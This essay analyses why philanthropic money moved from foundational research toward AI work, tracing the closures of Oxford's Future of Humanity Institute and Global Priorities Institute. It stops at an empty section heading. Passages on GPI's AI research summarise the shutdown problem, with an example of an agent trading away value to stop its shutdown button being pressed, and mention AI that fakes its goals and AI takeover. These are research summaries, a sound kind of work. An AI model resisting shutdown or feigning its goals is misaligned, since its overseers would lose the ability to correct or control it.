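# The shift of philanthropic money and talent from foundational research to AI policy and technical work

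## What was funded, what changed, and how a closure can be evidence

Since the mid-2000s, a small group of donors and institutions has supported research into how to do the most good with limited resources, and into what might decide humanity's prospects over centuries or longer. Most of the money and talent came from effective altruism, the movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. This support changed between 2024 and 2026. Two Oxford institutes that worked on the basic questions closed. The field's largest funder wound up its own research teams while multiplying its grants for work on artificial intelligence (AI), and the movement's best-known career adviser turned to AI too. Funders and researchers may well value basic research less than they used to, but a closure doesn't prove it. An institute can close for reasons unrelated to the worth of its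 research, as at least one of these seems to have done.

### Foundational research and work on AI

Foundational research is research on basic questions of value, method and long-term strategy, with no immediate policy or engineering use. One such question is how to weigh people who do not exist yet. In the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues point out that any policy with effects on the far future also changes how many people will ever live, and who they are. A planner therefore needs some way to value an added life. One family of theories sets a critical level of wellbeing, c, and counts a life with wellbeing w as adding w − c to the value of the world. A person with wellbeing 5 adds 5 if c is 0 but subtracts 1 if c is 6, so a future with a trillion such people would be very good in the first case and worth avoiding in the second.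 No experiment will settle where c lies, yet how much anyone should spend to prevent human extinction depends in part on it.

Another question is how to act when moral theories disagree. A person might put 90 per cent of their confidence in a theory on which some project does 10 units of harm, and 10 per cent in a theory on which it does 1,000 units of good. Weighting each verdict by confidence gives 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 10 = 91, so the project goes ahead even though the theory the person mostly believes counts it as harmful. This method also assumes that the theories measure good in the same unit, which is far from obvious. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* include a 2021 report by Newberry and Ord on a different procedure, in which each theory is given delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote.

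Work on AI has more immediate uses. Technical AI safety is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended. AI policy work, also called AI governance, is research, advice and advocacy on how governments and companies should govern AI. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invited projects in areas including law, international coordination and strategic analysis, with typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year.

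Foundational research overlaps with AI policy and technical work. Strategic analysis of AI can closely resemble foundational work on long-term strategy, and the Global Priorities Institute's publications include several papers on how to design an artificial agent that will let people shut it down. Effective Thesis' *Global priorities research*, a guide for students choosing a topic, lists one of the two closed Oxford institutes under applied research. Anyone who counts grants or researchers by category has to decide how to classify such cases, and those decisions can change the totals.

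The Global Priorities Institute expected its foundational research papers to do good either by reaching decision-makers directly or by drawing other academics to the same questions. The academic route takes years, which matters a good deal once funders start to suspect that they may have little time.

### The organisations and the dates

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study what it called big-picture questions for human civilisation. Much of its work was macrostrategy, the study of how present actions affect humanity's very long-term prospects, though Sandberg (2024) notes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the word only emerged in the later years. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), also at Oxford, did global priorities research, which is academic work, mainly in philosophy and economics, on how to do the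 most good with limited resources.

The funder Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It says it first supported AI safety in 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) that it would focus its active effort on artificial general intelligence.

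Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Transformative AI is AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. AI timelines are estimates of when either will arrive, and they drive much of the shift in funding and talent. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives shorter timelines as the first reason for spending faster, and 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) bases its case on the view that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade.

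Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Greaves and colleagues use a stronger version, which holds that one available policy is better than another mainly because of its effects on the very long-term future. Cause prioritisation means comparing whole problem areas, such as malaria and nuclear war. Cross-cause work compares interventions across areas, and within-cause work compares them inside one area.

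| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Bostrom founds FHI, at first for three years | Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy begins to fund AI safety | Coefficient Giving |
| 2016 | 80,000 Hours starts to rank risks from AI as its top problem | 80,000 Hours |
| 2018 | GPI opens | Global Priorities Institute |
| 2020 | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy freezes FHI's fundraising and hiring | Sandberg |
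| 2021 | FHI's AI governance team leaves the university to become an independent organisation | Sandberg |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes | Future of Humanity Institute |
| 20 March 2025 | 80,000 Hours announces its focus on AGI | Bowerman |
| End of July 2025 | GPI closes | Global Priorities Institute |
| During 2025 | Several long-serving AI strategy researchers leave Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving |
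| 18 November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and field-building in the year, against $168 million in 2024 | Coefficient Giving |

### Total, average and marginal value

"Research value" can mean three things, and a funder's decision usually bears on only one. Total value is all the good a field does. Average value is that total divided by the money or people in the field. Marginal value is the good done by the next pound or researcher.

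Suppose ten foundational researchers have produced results worth 100 units, an average of 10 each. If they took the best questions first, an eleventh might add only 2. A new recruit to AI safety might add 5, even if the average there is just 6. A donor could therefore fund the safety recruit without judging foundational research to be the worse field. Giving What We Can's *Global priorities research*, an appraisal for prospective donors, shows the same gap between past results and the value of further work. The charity credits global priorities research with a fairly strong track record but concedes that nobody can say whether highly valuable discoveries remain.

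A funder with budget B gives x to foundational research and y to AI work, and wants to maximize F(x) + G(y), where F and G are the good each field does. If each extra pound does less good than the one before, the best split has F′(x) = G′(y), so that the last pound does equal good in both fields. Coefficient Giving describes its traditional approach in almost these terms, as shifting money toward the higher return until the returns match. If AI work then becomes more productive at the margin, G′ rises and, with B fixed, x has to fall even though F has not changed.

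B was not fixed, however, because Coefficient Giving increased its total giving by more than half in 2025. When a budget grows, foundational research can gain money and still lose most of its share. For example, a rise from 20 out of 100 to 30 out of 600 takes it from 20 per cent to 5. A falling share is therefore weak evidence of a falling estimate. A fall in the amount while the budget grows is better evidence that the funder changed how it compares the two, though we still can't tell from it whether F′ went down or G′ went up.

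All of this concerns small adjustments, whereas closing an institute ends its best projects along with its worst. A funder who chose to close one would be judging that the institute's money and staff could do more elsewhere than if it stayed open, which is a much stronger judgement than declining to pay for an eleventh researcher. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its best grants were "deeply inframarginal", meaning far above its funding bar, but became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or more or less created the organisation. An institute that took years to assemble may likewise be worth more than its next grant application suggests.

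### Six explanations for a closure

A revealed judgement is a belief about value inferred from what someone funds or does, not from what they say. The inference works when the person was free to do otherwise and knew the relevant alternatives, but often neither condition is met. A closure or budget shift can result from a lower estimate of the research's value, a higher estimate of the alternative's value, conflict with a host institution, poor organisational fit, staff leaving, or success that leads others to take over the topic.

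If funders have come to think less of the research itself, funding for it should disappear across institutions. The clearest evidence would be a funder that has the money to renew a grant but declines, even though the host is willing and the staff want to stay, while similar groups at other universities lose support in the same years. A frank statement would help, but funders rarely criticize their grantees. When Good Ventures withdrew from several small areas of its giving, it called the decision "not reflective of the value of their work" and attributed it to its leaders' limited time and energy. It could have said this out of courtesy, but it also conceded that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good, which courtesy did not require.

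If an organisation moves to AI because it now values AI work more highly, everything outside AI should lose support, whether foundational or not. 80,000 Hours comes close to this pattern. It planned to do little or no investigation of careers in areas unrelated to AI, so nuclear security, which is not foundational research, lost out as well. It also said that its values had not changed. One critic took the decision to mean that 80,000 Hours considered the analysis of priorities finished, which would imply that it saw little value in further cause prioritisation. Koehler replied for 80,000 Hours that organisations have always needed an intermediate goal to aim at in order to do the most good. The announcement fits both readings, but whether 80,000 Hours keeps paying anyone to check that the goal is the right one would show which is correct.

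Conflict with a host institution can leave grant money unspent, because the host controls the contracts even when the funder has paid and the researchers want to work. Sandberg reports that a large part of a £13.3 million grant to FHI in 2018 went unspent because of limits on hiring, and by his account the institute's conflict was with its host faculty. He worked at FHI, so a record from the faculty's side would be a useful check. Still, the unspent money is evidence against the idea that the funder had lost interest.

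Poor organisational fit means the questions still matter to an organisation but the team it set up to answer them doesn't work well. One would expect managers to reassign staff, send the questions to another team or an outside group, and perhaps try a different design. Coefficient Giving's letter contains a hint of this. Its chief executive describes a wide gap between a good theoretical paper and a funding plan, and lists rebuilding an AI research team as a potential priority for 2026, which a funder would have no reason to do if it thought the questions worthless.

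To interpret staff departures, we need to know when people left and where they went. If they left before the team ended, its closure is weak evidence of the employer's view of the research. Their destinations are some evidence of their own view. A philosopher who drops their earlier questions for AI policy may think less of them, but one who continues with them at another institute has given no sign of that. The Coefficient Giving letter lists Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith among the big-picture AI strategists who left in 2025, and names Forethought and METR, two research organisations concerned with advanced AI, as excellent homes for such work.

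From the start, FHI's researchers hoped to find a neglected topic, show that progress was possible, and then "hand it off to others as the topic matures". If they succeeded, each topic should have more people and money after the closure than before, and the newcomers should be working on the same question, not just using the same name for different work. This has to be checked topic by topic. AI governance easily passes this test because FHI's governance team became a separate organisation. Population ethics is a harder case because the Global Priorities Institute wrote, on the page announcing its own closure, that its research agendas still had substantial room for further work. Sandberg acknowledges that many of FHI's successors are not much like FHI or have different goals.

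These causes also reinforce one another. A hiring freeze drives out staff, the depleted institute produces less, and the funder may then honestly lower its estimate. The order of events can help separate the causes, since doubts that arose after the freeze did not cause it. What the funder does after the closure is often more informative, because the host is no longer involved. A funder with a growing budget could pay the same people to do the same research elsewhere. If it does, the host was the main reason for the closure. If it doesn't, that is only some evidence of a lower estimate, since the team may have scattered by then and building a new institute takes far more effort than renewing an old one.

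## The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was short of money for its first decade and unable to spend the money it had in its last few years. Much of the public record comes from a final report by Anders Sandberg, who joined in January 2006, stayed until the end and published the report four days before the closure. Sandberg describes it as an oral history and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. The funder's pages largely confirm his account of grants and dates. His account of the motives of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, gives only one side of a long dispute.

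### From a three-year project to about forty staff

FHI began with a gift from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in the university's history. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a journalist's account that draws on interviews with former staff, reports that a small part of the gift paid for Nick Bostrom and a few colleagues for three years. The money came through what is now the Oxford Martin School, which supplied about 60 per cent of FHI's funding up to 2016. Private donors and the reinsurance company Amlin provided roughly 20 per cent each. Sandberg's figures for the three sources add up to about £4.4 million over more than a decade.

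That gave FHI little freedom. In the early years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. The European Union funded the first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement. Amlin later paid for research into whether insurers were creating a shared risk by all relying on the same catastrophe models. FHI's researchers found this work useful but not a natural fit.

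FHI turned toward AI well before it had much money. By 2010 its researchers had decided that human enhancement, though still popular with academics and the public, would probably matter less over the coming years than AI and global catastrophic risks. In 2009 Bostrom had started a book on existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity goes extinct early or permanently loses its potential. Its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, did not fund AI safety until 2015, so its money cannot have caused the turn. FHI's researchers moved their effort after comparing the topics themselves, much as funders did on a far larger scale a decade later.

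FHI found it much easier to raise money after *Superintelligence*. In 2015 its researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, and the European Research Council later awarded €2 million for work on decisions under radical uncertainty. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended £1,620,452 in general support, mainly for reserves and new hires. In July 2018 it made a much larger award of up to £13,428,434 over three years, usually reported as £13.3 million. This was about three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors combined had given FHI up to 2016.

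Under the 2018 award from Open Philanthropy, FHI was to receive £6 million up front, with further funds reserved for recruiting staff, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). Open Philanthropy's own page on the award, *Future of Humanity Institute*, lists $12,250,810 as committed and makes the remainder "conditional on successful hiring". The committed sum was a little over £9 million at the exchange rates of the time, or around 70 per cent of the maximum. The condition was sensible, since a donor has no reason to pay for unfilled posts, but it meant that whoever controlled FHI's hiring also controlled much of its income.

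Open Philanthropy intended the award for work on AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy. The largest parts were for a training programme for young researchers, the biosecurity team and the AI governance team, not for macrostrategy, the most clearly foundational of FHI's subjects. FHI was therefore combining foundational research with other work when it had the most money, so its closure would be imperfect evidence of what anyone thought of foundational research even if the reasons were public.

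In the years just before the pandemic, FHI reached about 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. Researchers could set up their own subgroups, including one on population ethics. The training programme, led by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, brought in young researchers for two years at a time, and FHI also funded doctoral students from nearly every division of the university. Ough reports that FHI had become larger than the Faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

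### Handing topics on

Sandberg compares FHI to a greenhouse, where researchers meant to develop each topic until it could survive outside, then hand it on and start another. Several projects roughly followed this pattern. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's work on automation, the source of the much-repeated claim that 47 per cent of jobs may be at risk, grew out of a programme connected with FHI and continued at the Martin School. The insurance research went to another Oxford institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and became its first executive director. By contrast, FHI mostly stopped working on human enhancement after deciding that other subjects mattered more.

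AI governance was the largest research area to leave FHI. FHI's researchers had come to think that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because companies and governments would still have to adopt it. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program, which published its first research agenda in 2018. The program became FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021 as an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

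Sandberg writes that the team left to escape the Faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. A more immediate cause was that Dafoe had the chance of a senior role at the AI company DeepMind. The university would not let him hold both posts, and the team's status as an Oxford centre depended on his holding both. The team had already been weighing the advantages of independence, including lower administrative costs. The departure was also partly the kind of handover FHI had always wanted, though Dafoe's change of job hastened it.

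GovAI now works on AI policy. It concentrates on the threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security, and studies regulation, international coordination and access to computing power. After that team left, the institute was smaller and its work was probably more foundational. Its newer work included a programme on digital minds, which studied the implications for ethics and policy if AI systems could be sentient, and Sandberg's research on the physical limits of what a civilisation could achieve.

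### How the freeze emptied the institute

FHI and the Faculty were getting on badly before 2020, as minor grievances accumulated on both sides. FHI's administrators joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The Faculty's complaints, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, included staff who used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments, and a SIM card that FHI bought for a guest and forgot to cancel, leaving the Faculty to pay the monthly bill.

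According to Ough, the Faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising late in 2020, though it occasionally eased the hiring freeze after negotiation. FHI's reputation outside Oxford was still rising then. Toby Ord, one of its senior researchers, had published *The Precipice*, a widely read book on existential risk, that March, and FHI's biosecurity team was working on the pandemic.

FHI could not survive a few years without hiring, as a department of permanent lecturers can, because most of its contracts lasted only two or three years. It deliberately kept contracts short because Oxford makes it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and short contracts allowed FHI to take a chance on unusual candidates and part with those who did not work out. Sandberg estimates that perhaps 30 per cent of the people FHI hired were offered an extension. If all 40 staff had been on first contracts, with 30 per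 cent extended and nobody replaced, only 12 would have remained after three years. FHI had several long-serving researchers and won some exceptions to the freeze, so the actual decline did not follow this calculation exactly, but by June 2022 the headcount was back to its 2017 level. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg (2024) concedes that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire".

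The freeze also kept FHI from using available funding for research. Sandberg blames the freeze and the Faculty's limited capacity to process new appointments for the large unspent part of the 2018 award. Jan Kulveit, who had led an FHI project forecasting the spread of COVID-19, wanted to extend it to the whole world and had an offer of philanthropic funding. The grant was too difficult for the university to accept because part of it would have paid outside software engineers, so the expansion never took place.

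Open Philanthropy kept giving after the freeze began. Its 2021 grants included $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's early-career researchers. That money was to go through the university, so the freeze cannot have been absolute. Another $400,000, for administration, went through an outside charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* dates that grant to November 2021. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI, totaling about $20.4 million. Lack of money did not close FHI, and Open Philanthropy is unlikely to have started paying for its administration if it had lost interest. Open Philanthropy's views in 2022 and 2023 are harder to judge, since a fundraising freeze would have kept new grants down whatever the funder wanted.

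Some of the damage came from within FHI. Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021 with a letter to Bostrom that he also shared with colleagues and a few allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who had put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. The letter eventually reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom told Ough that it had set FHI back administratively by about a year. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff said Oxford reacted badly to this.

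Senior staff considered moving FHI into one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university, or appointing a chief executive so that Bostrom could do only research. They also talked to the Faculty of Physics about a transfer, and when that failed they suspected the philosophers of blocking it. Leaving Oxford would have solved the hiring problem, as GovAI's example suggested, but they valued the connection with the university and stayed. Bostrom later said he wished he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

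In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of the remaining staff. One of them, the AI researcher Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure the following March from a university IT worker who needed his computer back. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

### The dispute over the reasons

The Faculty has never published its reasons for closing FHI, and Oxford has said very little. A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so, and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue work in the field. Ough sent a detailed list of questions and received the same statement. Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty in 2018, and FHI staff say relations worsened under him. He declined to comment.

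The closest thing to an official explanation is Bostrom's statement that the university told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Oxford has not contradicted him. Sandberg's account partly supports this explanation, because he says the Faculty was struggling to process FHI's appointments even before it imposed the freeze. The Faculty, a philosophy department that seldom hires, had to recruit dozens of people in several disciplines, on short contracts, for an institute larger than itself. Its staff presumably also had to handle many of those 308 emails.

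But lack of capacity does not explain why FHI in particular had to close. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy launched an Institute for Ethics in AI in February 2021, a few months into the freeze, with money from the financier Stephen Schwarzman. Within four months of FHI's closure, Oxford announced another group in the same Faculty, the Human-Centered AI Lab, which promised a home for big-picture thinking about AI. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions to FHI and had close ties to the same movement, stayed open in the Faculty for another 15 months. The Faculty was evidently willing to house research on AI and the long-term future, at least in a more conventional form.

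Bostrom says FHI closed because it would not conform. In remarks to the Guardian, which the Oxford Times reprinted, he described a growing "pressure to conform" and a "death by bureaucracy", and pointed out that most of the research team were not philosophers. Niel Bowerman, who was FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017 and later wrote 80,000 Hours' announcement on AGI, gave Ough a less heated explanation. He said the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued ideas that could improve the world.

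Sandberg accepts some of the blame on FHI's behalf. He writes that the institute put too little effort into university politics to form a stable relationship with its Faculty, and several times misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages. It also kept an informal structure after it had grown too large for one. In his later essay he compares Oxford to a coral reef, with FHI as a fish that outgrew its hole and upset the neighbours when it tried to enlarge it. Ó hÉigeartaigh was blunter, writing that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". These admissions are more credible than the complaints about Oxford, because former staff had little to gain by making them.

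The final report is more selective about the last years. It mentions neither Cotton-Barratt's letter nor Bostrom's suspension in 2023, and anyone who relied on it alone would think the trouble was almost entirely bureaucratic. Ough describes both episodes, but the Faculty would not talk to him, so most of his sources also worked at FHI.

The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In it he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. In January 2023 he learned that a critic, Émile Torres, was likely to publish the email, so he released it himself with an apology. The suspension, during which he was forbidden to contact his colleagues, left FHI without a working director for much of the year. By Ough's account, the university would not discuss the institute's future with anyone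 but Bostrom. In August it told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Bostrom asked whether the email had played any part in the closure, and says the university told him it had not.

Some critics nonetheless saw the closure as deserved. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* called it good news and suggested that Oxford was trying to distance itself from the kind of thinking in the email. The student newspaper Cherwell carried the same charge against FHI's ideas in its headline, *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*. The email was probably not the main cause of the closure, because it became public more than two years after the freeze began, when FHI had already lost much of its staff. It may still have contributed to the decision not to renew the contracts, which came only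 a few months after the investigation, when few people at Oxford were likely to be eager to defend the institute.

Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, told Ough that a good part of the institute's research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful to the understanding of global risk. She thought FHI should have studied the institutions and incentives that produce hazards such as AI and pandemics, rather than dividing existential risk into separate hazards. If the Faculty had closed FHI for reasons like hers, the closure would have been a judgement on the value of the research, but the only evidence that it did is weak. An academic from another department told Ough they had the impression that the philosophers did not have much regard for FHI. This account is second-hand, and it could refer to FHI's conduct rather than its research.

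### Which explanation fits

Conflict with the host institution fits the record best of the six explanations for a closure. The freeze came first and led to most of the departures and the unspent money. The funder's pages independently support Sandberg's account of this, showing an award tied to hiring and new grants after the freeze.

Poor organisational fit probably caused much of the conflict, so the two are hard to separate. FHI's size, mix of disciplines and habit of ignoring procedure seem to have mattered more than its subject. The Global Priorities Institute, which Ough calls less zany and more academically legible than FHI, outlasted it under the same Faculty. If the philosophers had simply objected to longtermist research, they would probably have closed both institutes at about the same time.

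The staff losses resulted mainly from the freeze. Dafoe and Cotton-Barratt also had their own reasons to leave, but the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) could have replaced them if it had been free to recruit. FHI also shrank partly because it had succeeded. Its closing statement stressed that AI companies, government agencies and nonprofits now pursue topics it had once worked on almost alone. But handing on a topic was meant to free researchers for the next one, not to end everyone's contract, and Sandberg believes FHI closed too early.

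A preference for AI explains much of what happened inside FHI: the end of the enhancement work around 2010, the technical hires, and the emphasis on AI governance in the 2018 award. It does not explain the closure, which ended FHI's remaining AI work as well as its macrostrategy research. A donor who wanted to move money from foundational research to AI would have had good reason to keep FHI open and let it continue to change.

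The remaining possibility is that someone thought the research was worth less than before. Open Philanthropy's grants up to the end of 2021 show no sign of this. The Faculty may well have had a low opinion of FHI's work, but if so, it was probably judging by the standards of philosophy journals rather than those donors use to compare research with other ways of doing good. The Faculty's internal papers from 2020 would be better evidence than another memoir by a former staff member. If they showed that the philosophers thought the research was poor before they found the institute hard to manage, it would seem much more likely that the freeze reflected their opinion of the research.

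## The closure of the Global Priorities Institute in 2025

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a more conventional academic body than FHI, and no public record shows that it clashed with the Faculty of Philosophy as FHI did. It still closed at the end of July 2025, only 15 months after FHI. The closing notice, *History of GPI*, gives no reason. General web searches found no later explanation from Oxford, from a funder, or from Hilary Greaves, Eva Vivalt or Adam Bales, who led the institute in turn. The remaining evidence is indirect: the subjects its researchers took up, the grant records, and a public reply that Vivalt wrote as she was leaving, eight months before the institute closed.

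### An institute built for academics

Oxford opened GPI in April 2018 in the Faculty of Philosophy, with close ties to the Department of Economics. The University of Oxford's launch notice, *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018), listed animal sentience, donor collaboration and moral uncertainty among the planned research topics. Greaves, a philosopher, was the first director. By early 2022, GPI had 15 full-time researchers. Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, took over as director in 2023, and GPI then added psychology to its research.

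GPI used conventional academic methods to try to change what academics studied. Its staff wrote for peer-reviewed journals and ran a working paper series that also accepted papers from outsiders. They held 20 workshops and two series of memorial lectures, and ran a summer fellowship for early-career researchers. GPI's predoctoral programme in economics prepared people for graduate study, and 14 of its alumni went on to universities including Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics.

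By academic standards this went well. GPI's philosophers published in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. According to Bowerman, the Faculty complained that FHI did not value the journals philosophers value, but that complaint would hardly apply to GPI. In economics, the papers on GPI's list from *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review* are by research affiliates, who held posts at other universities, while GPI's own economists published mostly in more specialised journals. GPI deserves some credit for bringing the affiliates together, but it is hard to tell which of those papers they would have written anyway.

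None of this shows whether the papers changed anyone's decisions. A philanthropist deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction could admire an article in *Ethics* and still think the next one would not change that amount.

### How far GPI turned to AI

GPI's early work centred on the long-term future. Greaves and colleagues' *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (2019) was organised around what they called the longtermism paradigm. In April 2023, Vivalt's *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* set out plans for more empirical economics, a wider network of economists and a move into psychology. AI was a modest addition, which she mentioned as something GPI was "looking into".

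The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, an undated research agenda that cites work up to 2023, calls AI "a new focus area for us". Some of its topics were philosophical, such as whose values an AI system should follow when people disagree. Others were closer to engineering or policy, such as how to detect a system that only pretends to share its trainers' goals, or whether to restrict access to computing hardware. The agenda still included comparisons between causes, such as when reducing AI risk should take priority over other work. It also argued that people need not accept longtermism, GPI's most contested idea, to worry about AI, since ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might be enough.

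In November 2024 GPI replaced its joint agenda with separate ones for philosophy, economics and psychology. The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) has four parts, whose lengths give a rough idea of how much had changed: 12 pages on the long-term future, 16 on mind and value, seven on AI, and ten on general problems of prioritisation. Adding the pages on living alongside digital minds brings AI's share to about 11 of the 45 pages. GPI revised the old longtermism material and gave it a plainer title, and it kept population ethics, infinite worlds and moral uncertainty when it added AI.

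The publication list shows a sharper change. Its four headings on AI and digital minds contain 34 papers, one of which is listed twice. All but two are dated 2024 or later or are still forthcoming. The two largest philosophy headings, on future generations and decision theory, have 67 entries between them, many from GPI's first years. Publication dates make the turn look more sudden than it was, because papers can take years to appear. A forthcoming survey by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek of economic growth under transformative AI was already circulating in 2020.

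Much of this work applied old methods to a new subject, and Elliott Thornley's papers on the shutdown problem are the clearest example. In an abstract on the Global Priorities Institute's *Research* page, he describes the problem as designing an artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Suppose an agent expects to produce 10 units of whatever it values if it shuts down today and 100 if it runs until tomorrow. An agent that maximizes those units would give up as many as 90 of them to stop anyone pressing the button. Thornley's remedy is to give the agent incomplete preferences. It would rank two outcomes if it shut down at the same time in both, but it would have no preference between shutting down today and shutting down tomorrow, so it would have no reason to give up any units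 to bring about either. Philosophers and economists had studied incomplete preferences for decades without AI in mind. In 2025 Thornley and four co-authors presented a paper on training agents to behave this way at a technical AI safety conference.

Other papers were closer to conceptual analysis. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) concedes that philosophers are often poorly placed to say how likely an AI takeover is. He asks what it would mean for AI to gain power and for humanity to lose it, and under what conditions the first would lead to the second. David Thorstad spent part of his time at GPI arguing against popular reasons for alarm, including the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. A donor who had already decided to spend on AI safety might have seen little use in paying for that argument, though such a donor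 probably needs that sort of check.

GPI's turn toward AI did not visibly help it with its main funder, which lists no grant to it after October 2023. Much of the newer work, in both psychology and philosophy, concerned digital minds, and Good Ventures decided in 2024 not to fund research on whether such minds matter morally. It had reversed that decision by October 2025, two months after GPI closed. No public evidence shows that GPI asked for money for this work, so the timing may have made no difference. Still, the 2024 decision shows that turning to AI did not necessarily mean doing work that funders wanted to support.

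### Who paid for it

The University of Oxford named three donors at GPI's launch. The financier Luke Ding committed over £1 million, which secured core posts including those of Greaves, William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen. The investor Shamil Chandaria committed £1 million for the institute's long-term stability. Open Philanthropy gave over £2 million, which according to its *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* was to pay for three early-career research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars.

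Open Philanthropy made five more awards, bringing its total to $17,626,434. It classified none of the six as AI grants. It placed the early ones under effective altruism and research on humanity's long-run future, and those from Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2022)* onward under global catastrophic risks. The 2023 award, described in Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2023)*, was for operating costs. It reached GPI through Effective Ventures Foundation, an outside charity that had also handled the grant for FHI's administration.

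| Award date | Amount | Stated term | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018, with a supplement in August 2019 | £2,410,953 ($3,112,969) | Five years | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | None given | More early-career fellows | Good Ventures |
| June 2021 | £2,391,333 ($3,333,997) | Four years | General support | Good Ventures |
| August 2022 | £2,005,206 ($2,296,001) | Two years | General support | Good Ventures |
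| February 2023 | £2,065,000 ($2,506,291) | None given | Operating costs | Good Ventures |
| October 2023 (two grants) | £2,395,000 ($3,078,461) | None given | Operating costs | Open Philanthropy |

The total leaves out some smaller support. Longterm Wiki's *University of Oxford — New Office for Effective Altruism Organizations* records another $776,271 from February 2020 for an office that GPI shared with FHI and two other organisations, including GPI's sister body, the Forethought Foundation. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report* (2024) also mentions grants that the charity and its donors made to GPI and FHI, but its description of the relationship gives no figures for them. Some of this money could have come from Open Philanthropy, so adding it to the total might count it twice.

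Open Philanthropy awarded about 45 per cent of its total funding for the institute in the 15 months from August 2022 to October 2023, and then nothing more. This does not look like a gradual loss of interest. The last awards may have been unusually strong support, or a way to keep the institute running while someone decided what to do with it. The institute would have needed operating money in either case.

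The June 2021 award also had a four-year term and would have run out in about June 2025, a month before GPI closed. If the research posts depended on such awards, a decision not to renew them would have led to a closure at about this time. The funder could have made that decision, but Oxford or GPI could equally have made it, since an institute without a permanent director may not apply for another four years of funding.

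### Vivalt's reply

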